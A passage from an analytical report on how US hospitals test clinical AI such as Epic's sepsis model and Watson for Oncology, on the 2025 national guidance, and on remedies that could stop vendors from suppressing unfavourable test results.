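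Testing was less likely to be reported by small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals, and by critical access hospitals, which are very small and remote. Nong and colleagues found more testing at hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. The hospitals that test least also use less predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in multi-hospital systems. When the hospitals that test least do use it, they often buy it "off the shelf", Nong said in *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests* (Becker's Hospital Review).

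Nong's team suggested that hospitals may skip tests for reasons including cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires testing, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. All of these reasons were plausible for ESM v1, which came free with software the hospital already had.

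### Do careful hospitals adopt AI more slowly?

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) examined whether hospitals that test their predictive models were slower to adopt generative AI, such as software that drafts notes. The study counted three practices: testing most or all predictive models for accuracy, testing them for bias, and monitoring them after launch. Among hospitals that already used generative AI in 2024 or planned to within a year, those with all three practices were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those with just one.

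Testing doesn't seem to keep hospitals from adopting AI. About 80% of the hospitals with all three practices either used generative AI or planned to within a year, compared with 48% of those with none. The careful hospitals mostly waited a bit longer. Everson and colleagues suggest that they could have adopted the technology earlier but wanted better evidence first. The study used data from only one year, so it can't show that testing caused the delay.

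The hospital's record vendor was at least as strongly linked to early adoption. Hospitals that already used predictive AI from their record vendor were 22.4 percentage points more likely to be early adopters than those that used only other sources. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of all hospitals used generative AI by 2025, so any head start gained by skipping tests was probably short.

### The 2025 guidance

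On 17 September 2025, two private bodies published national guidance on using AI in hospitals (CHAI, 2025). They were the Joint Commission, the main organisation that accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. It also advises hospitals to test on local data, to make more frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions than on administrative ones, and to report safety problems confidentially to an independent body.

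A hospital that followed this advice would have asked Epic the right questions, but the two bodies give no sample size, outcome label or pass mark. A hospital could follow the guidance and still run a weak test, such as one that used billing codes and included scores from after doctors had acted, and conclude that ESM v1 worked well.

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, support the aims but doubt that many hospitals can meet them. A hospital needs a committee, continuous monitoring and an executive who understands AI, and smaller hospitals are more likely to trust the vendor's assurances. About half of the general hospitals in Everson and colleagues' data have fewer than 100 beds. A market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders, reported by Advisory Board (2025), found that small hospitals planned to spend 2.3% of their budgets for IT quality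 or safety on overseeing AI, while large systems planned to spend 6.8%. The survey is small, but small hospitals also have smaller budgets, so 2.3% won't pay for much testing.

The guidance is not a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. Palmieri and colleagues think judges may still use it to decide what counts as reasonable care. A doctor could then argue that testing the software was the hospital's job. Hospitals that can't afford to comply would be in a difficult position, although courts may consider their limited resources.

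In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certificate for how hospitals manage AI. It does not evaluate individual products for the certificate, according to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026). Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced in July that it was the first health system to earn one. Its chief executive had once misunderstood where Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from, so a formal process for questioning vendors may be a real improvement there. The certificate does not prove to patients that the hospital's alerts are accurate.

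### Could hospitals share the work?

Palmieri and colleagues ask why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same evaluation. State agencies license doctors, so hospitals don't examine every new doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency does this for most clinical AI.

CHAI proposed to fill the gap with a network of private "assurance laboratories" that would test products for everyone. The Biden administration favoured the idea, but opponents of the plan doubted that the laboratories would be independent. According to Gizmodo, the Republican congresswoman Mariannette Miller-Meeks said at a hearing in May 2024 that such organisations showed signs of attempted "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its own regulation. Under President Trump, the deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join, according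 to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*.

The critics object to who would run and pay for the laboratories, and their worry about independence is fair. CHAI's backers included Microsoft and large health systems, and some start-ups shared revenue with it instead of paying a membership fee. A laboratory that depends on vendors for its income has a reason to be lenient. Public money, or fees from hospitals, would remove much of the conflict of interest.

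Becker's reported that CHAI had certified two laboratories, but by the end of 2025 the national network was "no longer in the works", according to Fierce Healthcare. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, calls the idea a mistake. Several groups have since offered or announced their own certificates.

A shared laboratory could do the expensive testing that doesn't vary much between hospitals. It could check once whether a model's accuracy depends on doctors' orders, or pay specialists to review 300 treatment recommendations. Local tests would still be necessary because each hospital needs its own threshold, but a small hospital would only have to confirm that its data reached the software correctly and count the alerts.

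Neighbouring hospitals could also pool their cases. Ten hospitals with 20 admissions a day each would collect 200 sepsis cases in about 15 days. They would still need to check each hospital's results separately, because the model can fail at one hospital even when the average is good.

### What these tests would miss

The sepsis test would very probably have stopped a hospital from relying on ESM v1, and the review of treatment advice would have had a good chance of exposing Watson's worst recommendations. The tests would have missed several of the other failures.

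A review of 300 summaries could not have tested the error rate that Pieces Technologies advertised. Even if all 300 were sound, the true rate could still be a thousand times the advertised one.

Reviewers might have caught Practice Fusion's opioid alert. They would probably miss a sponsored alert that steered doctors towards one of several acceptable drugs, because each recommendation would look reasonable by itself. They could learn of the payment only from the contract between the vendor and the drug maker.

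Hospitals could not have tested nH Predict this way at all, because they saw only the insurer's coverage decisions.

A silent trial of Epic's model in the autumn of 2019 would not have predicted the surge in alerts the following spring. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would also not have learned that the model could help patients get antibiotics sooner, as MetroHealth found in its randomised trial.

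The review of treatment advice is similarly limited, because it can show that a product is reasonably safe but not whether the hospital's doctors need it. A hospital with good oncologists could pay $1,000 a patient for advice they didn't need.

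## What would stop a company from setting aside its own bad results?

By the time a hospital tests a product, the vendor's staff may already know its worst faults. Research from other industries helps explain why that knowledge often stays with them. Several remedies might help, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect, and a determined company could evade them all.

### Why bad news stops

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. At some point, 34 of them had not told their bosses about a problem they thought important. One, who worked at a non-profit, said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". In 26 of the 34 cases, colleagues also felt unable to speak up.

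When asked why they stayed silent, 30% mentioned fear of a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% mentioned fear of damaging relationships, 25% said speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% mentioned fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion. SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice* cites later evidence that apathy may be more common than fear.

The sample was small and came from part-time MBA classes. Most people can probably remember keeping quiet at least once, so the 85% is also less striking than it looks. Still, the pattern fits IBM, where developers and oncologists confided their doubts about Watson for Oncology to Andrew Norden. But Norden spoke up in the slide decks he presented to the division's managers, so employees' silence can't explain what happened after that.

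Managers can also hear bad news and carry on, which researchers who study software projects call the "deaf effect". *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009) studied it in three laboratory experiments and a case study. Decision makers tended to dismiss a warning when they doubted the person giving it and thought the project was unlikely to fail. The deaf effect is closer to IBM's situation, although nobody has published what the managers thought of Norden's warning.

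The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a deadlier case, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in 1986. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at the company that built the booster rockets advised against launching below 53°F, because cold could damage the rubber seals called O-rings. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

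Vaughan found in the archives that people had followed NASA's own procedures, not knowingly gambled with lives as she had expected. Engineers had repaired the seals after earlier flights, the shuttle had kept returning, and the fault had gradually become an acceptable risk. She called this the "normalization of deviance". AHRQ's *Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) summarises two further causes she identified: groups kept knowledge to themselves, and people explained away test results they didn't want.

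A software vendor could slip into this more easily than NASA did. NASA's engineers could inspect the seals after a flight, but when a cancer patient dies, it is hard to tell whether bad advice contributed. Scattered knowledge could also explain why John Kelly, an IBM executive, described Watson's training data wrongly ten months after Norden's July deck. Norden's own warning fits Vaughan's account less well, because he judged a rigorous study by the risk it posed to the business. Vaughan looked for that kind of calculation at NASA and didn't find it. But she changed her mind only after reading NASA's records, and outsiders have seen only portions of two IBM slide decks.

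Bad results can also stay inside a company because it pays for the research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored drug and device studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

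| Finding | Ratio, industry-sponsored to other studies | 95% interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | No rating given |

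A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The harms figure is too uncertain to use because its interval includes 1, the value for no difference.

The usual checks for bias did not explain the gap. Industry-sponsored studies were about as sound as the others on most measures, and better at blinding (hiding who got which treatment). Some of the gap may be innocent, since companies could be choosing to test products that are likely to work. Bias can also lie in the conclusions alone. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in the independent animal studies, yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones.

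Lundh and colleagues found no difference between drugs and devices, but only four papers made that comparison, and the review did not cover clinical software separately. Watson's record contains a similar mismatch. Copenhagen and Manipal got the same agreement rate on IBM's measure but drew opposite conclusions about the product.

### A safety officer who can stop sales

A vendor could appoint a safety officer who can halt sales, reports to the board, and can be dismissed only by the board. In July 2017, an officer with Norden's information could have stopped new installations until someone had checked the software for errors like its recommendation of bevacizumab for a bleeding patient. At Epic, an officer could have made sure customers learned that UCHealth had found in 2019 that alerts came late.

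The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The Challenger engineers had the relevant knowledge but no power to stop the launch, and the deaf-effect experiments suggest that managers can easily disregard a warning when nothing obliges them to act on it. European device law already requires manufacturers to have a person responsible for compliance and forbids them to penalise that person for doing the job, but it doesn't explicitly give that person the power to halt sales.

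A company could evade the rule by tying the officer's bonus to sales, or by classifying dangerous errors as "product improvements" so that the officer never sees them. Even an honest officer might get used to a fault that recurs every month without a known injury, as NASA did. A written rule would help. It could, for example, stop sales automatically whenever the software recommends a drug despite a boxed warning that applies to the patient, and require the officer to explain any exception to the board.

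### Test plans registered in advance

Before a test, the vendor would file a public plan that fixes the patients, the outcome label, the scoring rule and a date for publishing the results. In the Manipal study, a registered plan could have made the first comparison the main result, instead of the higher figure obtained after the doctors' second review. For the first version of Epic's sepsis model (ESM v1), a plan would have shown buyers that the company was identifying sepsis by billing codes and including scores produced after doctors had acted, though it would not have stopped Epic from choosing that method.

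Bayesian Health's sepsis software shows the benefit, because buyers can see from the FDA's summary that it missed its own target.

Evidence from drug and device trials is less encouraging. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a full protocol available and 84% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of these products may have worked, since successful trials tend to attract citations. But the figures provide no evidence that publishing a protocol makes favourable results less common.

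A vendor can also run private tests first and register only the one it expects to pass. ESM v1 ranked patients much better at some hospitals than at others, so a company that knew which ones could have registered an honest study at the two hospitals where the model did best. To prevent this, vendors would have to register every test of a product on sale, including private ones, and somebody would need the power to inspect their records.

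### The right to publish

A contract can give a hospital the right to publish whatever it finds when it tests a product. Customers told IBM privately that they couldn't use Watson for most cases, and other buyers would have benefited from hearing it. If even a few dozen of the hospitals that used Epic's validation utility had published their results, they might have exposed ESM v1's weaknesses before 2021.

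The best evidence for this remedy is that customers wrote the studies that did most to correct the record on ESM v1. Elsewhere in medicine, companies often restrict publication. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR®*, say agreements that limit academic authors' independence are common. Such restrictions matter most when one company pays for much of the research. *Negative pressure wound therapy* reports that one manufacturer sponsored about two-thirds of the randomised trials of a device that treats wounds with suction.

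US law already protects some of this speech. The 21st Century Cures Act led to a rule against what ONC (2022) calls "gag clauses" in the contracts of companies that make certified health-record software. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications* gives the rule's text. A vendor may not restrict communication about six subjects: the software's usability, its security, its ability to exchange data with other systems, users' experiences, how users have used it, and the vendor's business practices in exchanging records. Vendors may not enforce older clauses that break the rule, and they must notify customers of this every year until they have amended those contracts.

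Safety is not a separate subject on the list. The vendor can't restrict a hospital's report of a hazard at all, even if it contains trade secrets, when the report covers one of the six subjects and goes to a government agency, an accreditation body or a patient safety organisation. A warning to another hospital is less protected, because the vendor may still apply the limits that the rule permits.

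The list doesn't mention accuracy either, which leaves the status of AI performance data uncertain. For a sepsis alert, the text suggests these answers:

| What a hospital wants to publish | Can the vendor forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Nurses' complaints about false alarms | No, because they are users' experiences |
| Sensitivity and PPV on the hospital's own patients | Probably not, if they count as users' experiences |
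| A screenshot of the alert | Generally not, but it may limit alterations and the number of images |
| The model's weights | Yes, if users can't see them |
| Findings from testing an unreleased version | Yes, at least until the product is on sale |

Results from a silent trial are the hardest to classify. Clinicians don't see the scores in such a trial, so a vendor's lawyer could argue that the results don't describe anyone's experience of using the software. The hospital could reply that running the trial is itself a use. Adding a sentence that names measured accuracy as a protected subject would settle the question.

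ONC describes the rule as covering certified software, so it probably wouldn't have helped Watson's customers, who bought a separate product. A record vendor might also argue that the rule doesn't cover a model it supplies as an add-on. The rule also can't remove a hospital's fear of offending a company it depends on.

The rule survives the deregulation of October 2026, in which ONC changed several conditions of certification but not the one on communications. ONC did remove the model cards, so vendors will no longer have to explain their models, though hospitals will still be free to discuss them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 items from the cards in their purchase agreements and again with each update. A large hospital group might get Epic to agree, but a small hospital would probably need to negotiate jointly with others.

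### Disclosing payments to reference customers

If a hospital's name helps sell a product, the vendor could be required to publish everything of value it gives the hospital, including fees, royalties, shares and discounts. Under such a rule, buyers of Watson could have learned whether Memorial Sloan Kettering earned money from each sale, and Epic would have had to publish how much of each Honor Roll grant depended on having a sepsis model.

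US law already requires many drug and device makers to report payments to doctors and teaching hospitals. For devices, the requirement applies to products that need FDA clearance or approval, so a vendor whose software needs neither may not have to report.

Disclosure alone has limited effect. Most clinical trial reports already state who paid for them, and Lundh and colleagues still found a gap between industry-sponsored studies and others. The statements let researchers measure the bias but didn't remove it. Vendors could also switch to rewards that are hard to price, such as early access to products, joint publicity or a seat on an advisory board. MD Anderson paid IBM, so a list of IBM's payments would not have revealed the hospital's own reasons to praise the project.

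### Fees that depend on results

Hospitals paid for Watson per patient, whether or not its advice helped. They could have held back part of the fee until independent doctors had confirmed that the advice was safe and had improved some decisions. IBM would then have lost money by ignoring the errors that Norden described. This would have had little effect on ESM v1, because the model was free. A hospital would have had to hold back part of its payment for the whole record system instead.

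A vendor may improve only what the contract measures. Suppose a hospital pays the vendor a bonus whenever its sepsis death rate falls from one year to the next. Even with a useless model, the vendor would earn the bonus in about half of all years by chance, and staff could also lower the rate by diagnosing more mild cases. A fairer contract would compare wards with and without the software and have someone other than the vendor or the project's managers count the results.

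Medicare is running a pilot in six states that shows what can happen when payment rewards the wrong thing. Its AI vendors help decide whether to approve care in advance, and part of their pay comes from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic, citing records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

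That doesn't prove the payment made the software stricter, because a cautious system might approve only the easy cases and leave the rest to people. But a vendor on those terms gains nothing by fixing a tool that approves too little. In the first three months, Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors, which it did not announce. The problems included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

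### Reporting outside the company

If managers hear a warning and keep selling, an employee can take it to a regulator. In 2017, someone at IBM could have sent Norden's July deck to the FDA, which would then have known about the criticisms in the deck a year before STAT published them.

Existing US whistleblower protections may not cover an employee who simply believes that a lawful product gives bad advice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies, such as IBM, who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The False Claims Act protects people who report fraud against government programmes and can entitle them to a share of the money recovered.

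The rule on gag clauses helps a little. It generally lets vendors restrict what their own employees disclose, but it protects hazard reports to government by "any person or entity", which should include a record vendor's staff. The rule does not itself provide compensation or a way to get a job back, so a company could obey it and still sideline someone who reported a hazard.

Better legal protection would probably bring out some reports, but fewer than its supporters might expect. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews, fear of punishment was only the fourth most common worry people mentioned. A law against dismissal does nothing for someone who expects to be ignored. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies, including a survey of healthcare workers, in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in employees' silence. A regulator could address that by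 replying to every report within a fixed time and explaining what it did.

### The case against more duties

Early products need blunt internal criticism, and people may stop writing it down if they expect outsiders to read it. Norden probably wouldn't have put his warning about a rigorous study on a slide if IBM had been required to publish it. A company with this duty might tell its staff to raise doubts only by phone, and then even a court would find no record of them.

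This is a good argument against forcing companies to publish opinions and drafts. It is much weaker against making them publish the results of planned tests and confirmed dangerous errors in products hospitals already use. The rule on gag clauses makes a similar distinction by letting vendors keep pre-market testing confidential. Companies would then have a reason to describe products already on sale as pre-market versions. Copenhagen's report, for example, called the version of Watson tested there a prototype, although the product was already on sale. A duty to disclose should therefore start with the first sale, whatever the company calls the version.

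The other objection is that heavy duties favour large vendors. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimated that its proposed cuts to certification would save each developer an average of 4,000 hours in the first year, roughly the work of two full-time employees. That is a tenth of the staff at a company of 20 people, but a negligible share at a company of 10,000. Most of those hours had nothing to do with AI, and the final rule cut less than the proposal, but any fixed amount of paperwork is a greater burden on a small firm.

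Publishing results can help small companies. A small rival with a better model than ESM v1 had no easy way to prove it. If every vendor had to publish results measured by the same method, the rival could use its results to win customers. Regulators could also scale the paperwork to the number of hospitals using a product, but still require every vendor to report dangerous errors, because errors in a small company's software can kill patients.
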